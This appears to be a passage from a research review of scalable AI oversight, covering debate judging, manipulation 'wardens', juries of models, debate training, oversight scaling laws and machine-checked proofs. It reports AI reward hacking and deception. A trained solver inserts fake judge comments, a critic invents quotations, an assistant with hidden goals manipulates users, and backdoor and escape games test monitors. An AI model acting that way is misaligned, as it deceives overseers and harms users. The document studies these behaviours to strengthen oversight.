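Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and could earn a bonus for naming the real culprit. On average, the techniques moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). In an evenly balanced case, a side would win about 58.6% of the time if it used them and about 41.4% if its opponent did. Estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant alone because only a fraction of the participants saw each one. The study therefore provides good evidence that such rhetoric works on people, but little evidence about which kind works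 best.

The researchers first had six language models judge each manipulated debate. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore come from rhetoric that had already swayed at least one model, and ordinary jargon or padding may have less effect. But training against a judge also selects for whatever works on that judge, so a system trained against human judges might sway people more than speeches screened on models.

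A more serious limitation is that the opponent never responded to the manipulation. Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulating side's arguments and rebuttal and kept the other side's speeches from the ordinary debate, so nobody pointed out a fallacy or asked what the jargon meant. The result shows that judges don't fully discount such rhetoric on their own, but not whether it would still sway them after a good opponent objected. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, which may explain some of their effect.

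Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order. But each story had a fixed order, with that side first in two stories and second in the other two, so the difference could also have arisen because the first two stories were easier to judge. Overall, judges were right only about half the time, in debates with rules against inventing facts.

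Only 88 people correctly identified which side was using a manipulative technique. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Among those who explained their verdict, people who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Both comparisons are correlations, and better judges may also be better at spotting manipulation and focusing on evidence. Still, the results suggest that it is worth testing whether judges do better when they are warned about manipulation or directed to the evidence.

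### Judge hacking and juries

A system hacks a judge when it wins by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right. The debate theorems don't rule this out because they assume the judge answers the last small question correctly. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, identifies systematic human error as a weak point of debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that something similar happens when a model judges another model during training, but that an opponent reduces the problem. Liu and colleagues told their debaters which techniques to use, so their experiment doesn't show whether training would lead a system to discover them.

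Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued in 2026 that a dishonest debater could win by steering the debate towards claims that judges systematically misjudge, and that a diverse jury might limit this. For example, if a debater could end the debate on any of 10,000 small claims, a single judge with a 5% error rate would get 500 of them wrong. A majority of three such judges would be wrong on about 70 claims if their errors were independent, and a majority of seven would be wrong on about 2.

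A debater needs only one such claim, so even the jury of seven is unsafe if the debater can find either of the remaining two. The calculation also assumes that the judges make different mistakes, which may not be true. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small language models was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

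Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury. They formed 72 three-person human juries by combining the verdicts of participants who had separately judged the same debate. Majority verdicts were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by each judge's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. These final accuracies were the highest for people in the study. They are also close to the 65% expected from a majority vote of three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time.

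The groups did not overcome shared false beliefs. After the debate, the weighted vote was right 86% of the time when most members had started with the right general belief, and 44% of the time when most had started with the wrong one.

Letting judges talk to each other did not help in another experiment, where people discussed the debate in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. When a person instead exchanged arguments with two language models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, though the increase could be due to chance.

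Discussion among models sometimes made their judgments less accurate. The accuracy of panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when they had to reach a consensus. Even without that requirement, a copy that alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a copy that alone had the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not reliably improve accuracy. Discussion did raise the accuracy of seven-judge panels drawn at random from five different models, from 58.3% to 64.3%. This supports using diverse panels, but the researchers had also given these models different personal backgrounds to imitate, so they can't tell which kind of diversity helped.

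None of these tests included a debater who was looking for the jury's weak points. The debaters argued for statements the researchers had assigned them, so the results measure how well a jury does on average, not how well it resists judge hacking.

### Critiques and warnings

A model can also help a judge by criticising an answer, without a second system to defend it. Saunders and colleagues (2022) used models to criticise their own output. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained models to critique other models' work on tasks such as coding. A critique can help the programmer with a 2,000-line change decide where to look.

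She still has to decide whether the reported fault is real. Suppose a critic reports serious faults in 80 of her team's 100 faulty changes, but also in 90 of the 900 sound ones. More than half of its reports are false alarms. If the team rejects every change with a report, the share of sound changes it rejects doubles from 5% to 10%. If reviewers tire of false alarms and start to ignore the reports, the critic no longer helps. A debate would let the agent that wrote the code respond to a false report, but the agent could also try to explain away a real fault.

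In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) measured both the benefit and the false alarms of a different kind of help. The warden is a language model that reads a person's conversation with an AI assistant and privately warns the person of possible manipulation. It can't block or change what the assistant writes, and it never communicates with the assistant.

In the experiment, 120 people each made four decisions with advice from an AI assistant, Gemini 3 Flash. They chose a job candidate, a business strategy and an investment, and decided how much access to their files to give a coding agent. In two of the four decisions, the assistant had a hidden goal that went against the person's interests, such as selling a fund with a high broker fee. Half of the conditions included a warden, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

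The manipulative assistant succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden reduced its success rate by 38 to 45 percentage points for the strategy, the investment and the file access, but by only 19 points for the job candidate, a reduction that was not statistically significant. The warden doesn't seem to need to be as capable as the assistant, because weak wardens worked almost as well as strong ones in simulations with models in place of people.

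When the assistant was honest, the warden reduced the share of people who made the right decision by an average of 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring case, it often wrongly flagged an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths as an attempt to steer the person. In the investment case, it sometimes flagged honest advice about expected returns as possible manipulation.

A warden's value depends on how common manipulation is. In 100 conversations with a manipulative assistant, it prevents about 35 bad decisions. In 100 conversations with an honest one, it causes about 9. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the warden does more good than harm only when at least one conversation in five is manipulative. If giving in to manipulation is ten times as harmful as ignoring good advice, the threshold falls to about one in forty. These figures may overstate the harm from false alarms, because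 people who refused an honest coding agent access to a folder usually offered it the specific files it needed.

The assistant in this experiment did not try to get past the warden. A system trained against a warden might learn to manipulate people in ways the warden doesn't detect, or to make honest critics look manipulative. This kind of warden also checks for signs of manipulation rather than factual errors, so it may find nothing to warn about when an assistant sincerely recommends the wrong fund.

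## Experiments with weaker models as the judges

Michael and colleagues' comparison of debate and consultancy used 250 verdicts from human judges. Training a model or testing a dozen variants of a method takes far more, so researchers often use a weaker language model as the judge instead of a person. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 976 debates about programming problems cost about $58, not counting the answers under debate. Researchers can also set the capability gap by choosing which model judges which, and they can rerun the same cases with a different judge.

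A model is an imperfect substitute for a human judge. It doesn't get tired or face a deadline, and it may already know the answer, which is one reason Carro and colleagues found that debate had mixed effects on models but clearly helped people. As *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* points out, the judge and the debaters also tend to have similar designs and training data. The gap between them may differ in kind from the gap between a person and a far more capable system.

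### A second model as critic

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended such experiments from one reading task to nine, including maths, programming, logic and questions about images. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

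A harder test is whether judges do better with debate than with no help. They did when the debaters could quote from an article that the judges couldn't see, though judges that read the article themselves did at least as well. On the other tasks, debate gave judges little or no advantage. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is partly because developers train models to answer questions and not to judge debates.

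In another setup, the consultant chose which answer to defend, which is closer to ordinary use. The judge was equally convinced whether the consultant chose the right answer or the wrong one, so its approval was no evidence that the answer was right. When the consultant faced an opponent, the judge accepted slightly fewer right answers and far fewer wrong ones.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* let both sides say what they believed. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. One model, the proposer, wrote an answer. A second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was right. In consultancy, the proposer defended its answer with no critic. The table shows how often the judge was right.

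| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Answer alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 75.8% | 80.8% | 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 63.0% | 69.7% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 78.3% | 80.5% | 87.9% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 83.3% | 81.9% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 74.9% | 76.4% | 77.6% |

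Debate clearly beat consultancy for the first three pairs and made no measurable difference for the other two.

Most of the judges' errors were accepting wrong answers. The researchers tested each pair in four formats, the fourth being a debate that stopped after the critic's first message. In 14 of the 20 combinations of pair and format, wrong acceptances made up at least 70% of the errors. Accepting a wrong answer also does more harm in training, because it rewards flawed reasoning, while rejecting a correct answer only withholds a reward.

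The one-sided defence in consultancy also made both judges much easier to mislead. Gemini 3 Flash accepted about 36% of the wrong answers when it saw only the answer, 49% when the proposer had defended it and 22% after a debate. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 40%, 70% and 47%. Consultancy still made both judges more accurate overall, because it convinced them of more right answers, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the rise in wrong answers accepted.

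In the three pairs that gained from debate, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. The gpt-oss judge often failed to check. In one case, a program printed 4 for an input of 0, where the right output was 1. The critic pointed to that input, although it misreported what the program printed. The judge replied that the program had a special rule for 0, which it didn't, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. Another model reviewed a sample of this judge's correct verdicts and found that the judge had done its own checking in 82% of them after consultancy, but in only 31% after debate.

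Where debate helped, the judge became about as accurate as the critic after the critic's first message, and later rebuttals changed almost nothing. When the researchers also used Qwen3.5-122B as the judge, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 on macro-F1, a score that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. Simplifying the original judge's instructions reduced the advantage to 7.3 points. In both cases, the judge did better in consultancy, while its results in debate hardly changed. Debate in this experiment mainly gave the judge the opinion of a better-informed critic, and the critic was not rewarded for winning.

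Errors in the answer key can mislead researchers. In an earlier experiment with other programming tasks, debate seemed to raise the judge's false acceptance rate to 90%, compared with 30% when the judge saw only the answer. The researchers traced this to flaws in the tasks. A review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and the last day, but its tests expected one day fewer, so they failed two correct programs that the judge had accepted.

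### Cooperation in place of debate

If the benefit comes from an honest second opinion, the two models may not need to be opponents. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two models start with different answers to an expert-level question, one of them right. In each round, they look for the claim their disagreement depends on, and each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker judge then reads the exchange and picks an answer. Judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% in a standard debate, which is about what guessing would give.

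However, the judge has little to do once the models agree. Suppose they agree on the right answer in 50% of cases, agree on the wrong one in 20%, and disagree in 30%. A judge that accepts every agreed answer and guesses on the rest is right 65% of the time. Even if it settled every dispute correctly, it would be right only 80% of the time, because it would still accept the shared errors. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models reason honestly, and say that their method and debate are about equally vulnerable if the models don't.

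### Training through debate

That assumption is hard to keep once training rewards a model for convincing the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tests this case. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which puts a language model in the place of RLHF's human raters. A team at Google DeepMind, including several of the researchers from the 2024 study, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems:

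1. In the role of solver, the model writes a solution that ends in an answer.
2. In the role of critic, the same model reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether the answer is right. If six votes favour the solver, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model in both roles. The judge never changes.

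For comparison, the team also trained the same model without a critic and, separately, directly on the true answers. In the other runs, they used the true answers only to measure the results. The judge solved about 67% of the problems on its own. The model started slightly below that and soon passed it.

Reward hacking shows up here as a growing mismatch between the judge's verdicts and the truth. The team measured it with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). If the judge accepts a right answers and c wrong ones, and rejects b wrong answers and d right ones, then

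MCC = (ab − cd) / √((a + c)(a + d)(b + c)(b + d)).

The MCC is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. In the earlier example, the reviewer accepted 720 of 800 right answers and 20 of 200 wrong ones, so her MCC was 0.73. It fell to −0.15 once the system could always find a wrong answer that she would accept.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and the solver's accuracy also fell after an early peak. The solver learned to insert remarks posing as comments by the judge or the critic. These appeared about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Nobody had told the solver to deceive anyone, so this is good evidence for the selection argument, at least when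 the judge can't learn. A human judge, though, would probably notice a solution that impersonated them.

With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with training on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the latter two. Accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and didn't collapse afterwards, though the team doesn't know why it rose no further. That stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers need RLAIF for tasks without an answer key, where they can't see when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop training.

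The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward when the judge rejected them, and by late in training it rarely admitted that a solution was correct. Many of its objections correctly identified steps the solver had skipped, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer. The judge tended to favour long critiques, and the critic won on almost every problem. The team thinks training through debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented judge hacking in this experiment, but they also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with easier problems. Their solver became more accurate, but their critic exploited the judge with spurious objections.

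A weaker judge made the problem worse. When the team turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to under fifty words, the critic bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge. Rebuttals can therefore help against a dishonest critic, even if they add nothing when the critic is honest.

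Hacking was faster when the judge compared two solutions, the usual format for collecting human preferences, than when it assessed one at a time. The team also trained a critic on the true answers. The critic learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth, which limits how much even an honest critic can help.

### How success falls as the gap grows

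All these experiments used a few fixed pairs of models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the chance of successful oversight changes with the size of the gap. They measured it in Elo points, a rating system from chess. If the overseer has rating G in a game and the system it oversees has rating H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

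An overseer 400 points behind therefore wins one game in 11.

A model that is 400 points ahead in general ability may be more or less than 400 points ahead in a particular game. Engels and colleagues had many models play four games in both roles and worked out how skill in each role rises with general ability, as rated by Chatbot Arena. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points ahead in general ability.

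| Game | How the overseer wins | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the one hidden enemy among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | The judge picks the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | The reviewer flags a program with a hidden backdoor, or the backdoor doesn't work | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor keeps an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

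Debate looks far better than the other three, but a judge who tossed a coin would succeed 50% of the time.

These estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage in some game when both sides are equally capable, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. Against a system 400 points ahead, the advantage and the gap cancel out, so the overseer wins half the time. With two steps of 200 points each, the overseer wins 76% of the time at each step and 58% of the time at both. With three steps, the chance that all of them succeed falls to 56%. If the game favours the system when both sides are equally capable, a single step seems to be best.

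In Debate, more capable judges did better and more capable debaters were no better at misleading them, which is encouraging. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attackers more than the reviewers, because more capable attackers wrote more backdoors that worked. The stronger models' working backdoors were no harder to spot.

The percentages depend heavily on the rules of each game, such as the number of villagers or the use of a narrator model to decide whether the AI has escaped. The models also misbehaved because they were instructed to. The study is therefore better evidence that oversight gets harder as the gap widens than of how often it would fail in practice.

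### Judges that make the same mistakes

Developers could also combine several weak judges in a vote. Suppose three judges are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least two of them are wrong with probability

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%,

so voting almost halves the error rate. If they all make exactly the same errors, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time, and the second and third judges add nothing.

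Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where real models fall between these extremes. Nine models from seven model families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people served as the key. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then k judges are worth about

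k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. With φ at 0.39, the nine models were worth 2.2, and no number of judges with that correlation could be worth more than about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time. Its best member managed 71.8%, and nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, but if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such pair. The models may have read some of these sentences in a reasonable way that most people didn't share, so the figures probably overstate the number of real mistakes. But weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy hardly helped, and on two other sets of questions the best single model beat the panel.

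The judge models in *SLMJury* gained almost nothing from voting, even though they had the reference answer and mostly had to compare it with a student model's solution. Their accuracy fell when they could criticise each other's verdicts and revise their own, in every arrangement the researchers tried.

More capable models may share even more of their errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models on multiple-choice questions, using a measure of similarity that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this continues, a panel of the best available judges will miss more of the same errors, while the errors that models still make become harder for people to find.

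Model judges also favour models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the same questions (51% against 41%). Preventing models from judging their own work would therefore not remove the bias. Epoch AI, the research organisation that tested models on its staff's tasks, reported in November 2026 that the models also preferred their own output to better human work.

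Differences between models help when a weak model's labels train a stronger one. Goel and colleagues tested this with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. The strong models started at 75.1% accuracy on average, below their weak supervisors' 79.2%, because the supervisors had already trained on the task. After training on the supervisors' labels, the strong models reached 82.5%, so they hadn't just copied their supervisors' errors. They gained most on tasks where the two models' mistakes had differed most at the start. A developer choosing a supervisor model therefore has reason to consider which mistakes it makes as well as how many.

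## Machine-checked proofs that no person has read

A clever argument can lead people and language models to accept a wrong answer, but it has no effect on a proof checker, a program that uses fixed rules to test whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. In 2026, AI systems produced checked proofs of famous conjectures, and these proofs are far too long for anyone to read, so people can now know that a theorem is true without understanding why.

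### How a proof checker works

Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians. A user writes a statement and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks the proof.

Suppose Lean's library contains the theorem that the square of any even number is even, and a proof that 6 is even. To prove that 6² is even, a user gives the kernel both, along with the number 6. The kernel puts 6 into the theorem, checks that the supplied proof shows that 6 is even, and checks that the result matches the statement to be proved. If either check fails, it rejects the proof. A long proof consists of a huge number of these small steps.

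Writing out every step of a formal proof used to take people years. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and has about 500,000 lines (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had generated in 11 days.

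### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line in the complex plane. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and the hypothesis, if true, would give the best possible limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from its expected value.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He posted a four-page note but no paper, as Maier (2026) describes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

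*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the communities that develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks on computers at the University of Waterloo. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that Lean's kernel accepted every one. A second, independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the main theorems depend on and found no errors. Rubinstein used Claude to run these checks, but he published the scripts so that others can repeat them.

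On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same theorems. Six kernels accepted it. Someone reading one line a second could finish it in under three working days, but probably wouldn't learn why the theorem is true. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to explain why, with help from several AI systems. The 265-page draft of 22 November reduced the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions stated in ordinary number theory and relied on the Lean code for the proofs of all thirteen. Mathematicians could therefore use the theorem before anyone had finished explaining it.

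### What people still have to check

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A careless Lean version allows a, b and c to be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

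This slip would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false version. A slip that made the statement trivially true would be more dangerous. For example, no natural number is negative, so a statement that covered only cases where a is less than 0 would have a very short proof. That proof would pass every checker, and the result could still be named "FermatsLastTheorem".

Code released with a paper may prove something other than the paper's main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. For about 38 of those 290, the code doesn't state the main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4.

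The Riemann proof didn't have this problem, because the formal statement was older than the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they wrote it for Mathlib in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The statement is that any complex number at which the zeta function is zero has real part 1/2, unless it is a negative even number or 1. The number 1 is excluded because the zeta function is undefined there, but Lean has to assign it a value. Experts had vetted this statement. The Lean community put it in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Neither Alpöge nor Claude could have made the task easier by changing it.

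A short statement can rest on very long definitions. The company Axiom announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Anyone who wants to confirm what it proves has to read about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. According to the Xena post, its writer hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the hardest of these definitions, and the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system could prove the theorem. That is good evidence against accidental errors, since a wrong definition would often make the theorem false, but much weaker evidence that the system didn't adjust the definitions until it found something it could prove. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports formalizing mathematics on a large scale but warns that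 doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

A proof can also contain an unproved assumption. Lean lets users declare axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof, so anyone could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Comparator, a program documented by Lean, guards against this. It takes a trusted file with the statement, a file with the submitted proof, and a list of permitted axioms. Rubinstein found that the Riemann proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, one of which allows a proof to choose an element from any non-empty collection.

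### Who checks the checker

The kernel is software, and a bug in it could let a false proof through. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026. Some people worried that an AI system would exploit one instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner has not seen a system do this without being told to try.

The usual defence against bugs in a checker is to run several checkers, because an invalid proof would have to exploit a bug in each. The Lean Kernel Arena tests checkers on both valid and invalid proofs, and ranks highest those that accept the fewest invalid ones. This is the same idea as planting faults to measure how many a human reviewer finds.

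Breitner also supervised Claude in writing a checker, con-leche, and a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement, provided that set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked that proof. As de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still have a bug. Lean therefore comes with a second version in another programming language, which is very unlikely to share that bug.

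Claude wrote both the Riemann proof and con-leche, one of the programs that checked it. That would be worrying if con-leche had been the only checker, but the official Lean kernel also accepted the proof, as did checkers that several other people had written in different languages. They all worked from an exported copy that can't run code, which matters because Lean is also a programming language, and a Lean file could in principle tamper with the computer that compiles it.

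### What five experts added

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. In October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated, machine-checked proof that the theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object in four dimensions. OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five experts, who withheld it during their review, and many people objected to the delay.

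The committee relied on the computer to check that the steps were valid. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". In early November they were comparing the definitions and statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They found that OpenAI's formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so they wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed.

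No proof checker could have found this weakness, because the original theorem was true and its proof was valid. Finding it took people who know what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory. People had agreed on the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis beforehand, but here OpenAI supplied both the proof and the statement meant to show what the proof had achieved.

The committee also concluded that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work it builds on. Lean records which theorems a proof uses, but not who first had the ideas. Missing credit doesn't affect whether a theorem is true, so it may not matter to a reader who only wants to use the result, but it will matter to the people who did the earlier work.

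This kind of review is slow, and very few AI outputs will ever get weeks of attention from five leading experts. On 25 November, the committee released the rest of the OpenAI material it held, marked as unassessed, because it didn't want to delay publication any further while physicists had no agreed policy.

### What persuasion can still reach

In Google DeepMind's debate training experiment, a model fooled a weaker judge by adding remarks disguised as the judge's own comments. The same trick would not work on Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, because comments and explanations never reach it. Repeated attempts to get a false proof accepted would also fail, unless the kernel has a bug. If someone discovers one, developers can fix it and recheck every earlier proof.

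People can still be misled about what a valid proof establishes, because they rely on the theorem's name, the announcement and often an AI-written summary, all of which can overstate the result. A system optimizing for approval would succeed more easily by overstating the result in these descriptions than by trying to get an invalid proof past the proof checker's kernel.

The larger limitation is that a checker only helps with claims that people can state formally, such as some claims about software. According to slides from Lean (2026), a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. The proof covers every file within the size limit, which testing could not do. But a pair of programs that copy their input would satisfy the same theorem without compressing anything. The theorem also doesn't cover speed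 or compatibility with files from other versions of zlib. The AI's version passed zlib's test suite too, which is useful evidence on points the theorem leaves out.

The programmer with the 2,000-line change could ask for a similar proof, for instance that no user can open another user's files. She could then approve that property without reading the code, as long as she had carefully read the statement being proved. She would still have to judge the rest of the change herself, including anything the customer wanted that nobody can state formally.

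### Proofs about what an AI system will do

Some researchers want to extend this kind of guarantee to the behaviour of AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed an approach with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which supplies a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

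The guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of harm.

Suppose the system controls a warehouse robot, and the specification is that the robot must never hit a person who is standing still. In the world model, the robot moves at 2 metres per second, detects people at least 1 metre ahead, reacts within 0.1 seconds and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. It travels at most 0.2 metres before braking and 2²/(2 × 4) = 0.5 metres while braking, so it stops within 0.7 metres. This is less than 1 metre, which proves that the robot meets the specification in the model.

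If the floor is wet and the robot can only brake at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 1.2 metres to stop and may hit someone. This can happen even though the proof is valid, because the proof relies on a world model that is wrong.

The critics' main objection is that proofs are about symbols and can't provide strong guarantees about the physical world. Andrew Dickson argued this in a 2024 forum post, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He thought the threats people worry about most, such as engineered diseases, involve systems too complex to model in the necessary detail.

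One reply is that the model doesn't have to be exact, as long as it includes the worst case. If the model allows for a wet floor, the robot is still safe at speeds up to about 1.8 metres per second, so it loses only a tenth of its speed. This approach is much more restrictive for an agent that writes to people, because the model has to cover how they might react. A model that allows every possible reaction would rule out almost every message, and one that allows only some needs a reliable theory of human behaviour, which nobody has. The objection therefore seems decisive for general-purpose agents, at least for now, but not for a robot with one job.

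Software is an easier case, because the rules of the programming language supply much of the world model. Even there, Yao (2026) reports in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, verified code is still so expensive to write that developers rarely use it in production. Max Tegmark, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, supervised the thesis. The cost of verified code may fall quickly, as it did for formal proofs in mathematics.

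If proofs became easier to produce, people would still have to check the world model and the specification. An AI system that helped write them could choose a model in which its own plan looks safe, much as a prover could choose convenient definitions. People could prevent this by settling both before the system proposes a plan, just as Mathlib already contained the statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Claude proved it. They could also write each physical assumption as a separate axiom, such as "the floor is dry", so that Lean would list the ones a safety proof depends on and reviewers would know what to check.

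## Human review in everyday work and in law

For most work, nobody can write a formal statement for a proof checker to test, so people check it by reading. This kind of review is easiest to observe in software, because code-hosting sites record who reviewed each change and what they wrote. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can comment on before it becomes part of the program.

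*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double the pull requests each completed. Ten months later they had roughly done so, and the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. Total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that got a substantive human review fell from 39% to 21%, and approvals without comment doubled.

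Reviewers were working at least as hard as before. If these figures cover the same period, then for every 100 pull requests at the start, people gave 39 a substantive review. By the end, those 100 had grown to 310, and people reviewed about 65, which is 11% more per reviewer. The number without a substantive human review rose from 61 to 245. AI reviewers covered many of these, and the company later began to approve some changes automatically.

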